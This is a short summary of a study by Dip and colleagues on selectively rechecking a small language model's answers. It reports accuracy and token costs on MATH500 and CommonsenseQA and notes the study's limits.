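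Almost all of the gain on MATH500 came from finishing attempts that had been cut off. About 45% of the short attempts had run out of tokens, and rechecking raised their accuracy from 11.9% to 48.7%. The completed attempts were already 98.2% accurate, and always rechecking them lowered that to 97.8%. A simple classifier that used signals such as whether the attempt had hit its token limit scored 75.9%, nearly as high as the 76.3% for one built on a language model.

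Dip and colleagues therefore recommend setting a suitable length limit for the first attempt before adding any rechecks. Selective rechecking is then mainly useful for keeping a record of explicit checks or limiting how often a second pass makes a right answer wrong. The results come from one small model, and a model that rarely reaches its length limit would gain less from either method.

On CommonsenseQA, rechecking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. A vote among five answers raised accuracy to 78.4% but used about five times as many tokens as one answer. In some of the failures that Dip and colleagues read, the model repeated its wrong derivation when it rechecked. On such questions, a classifier that predicts whether rechecking will help can at best save the tokens a second pass would use.
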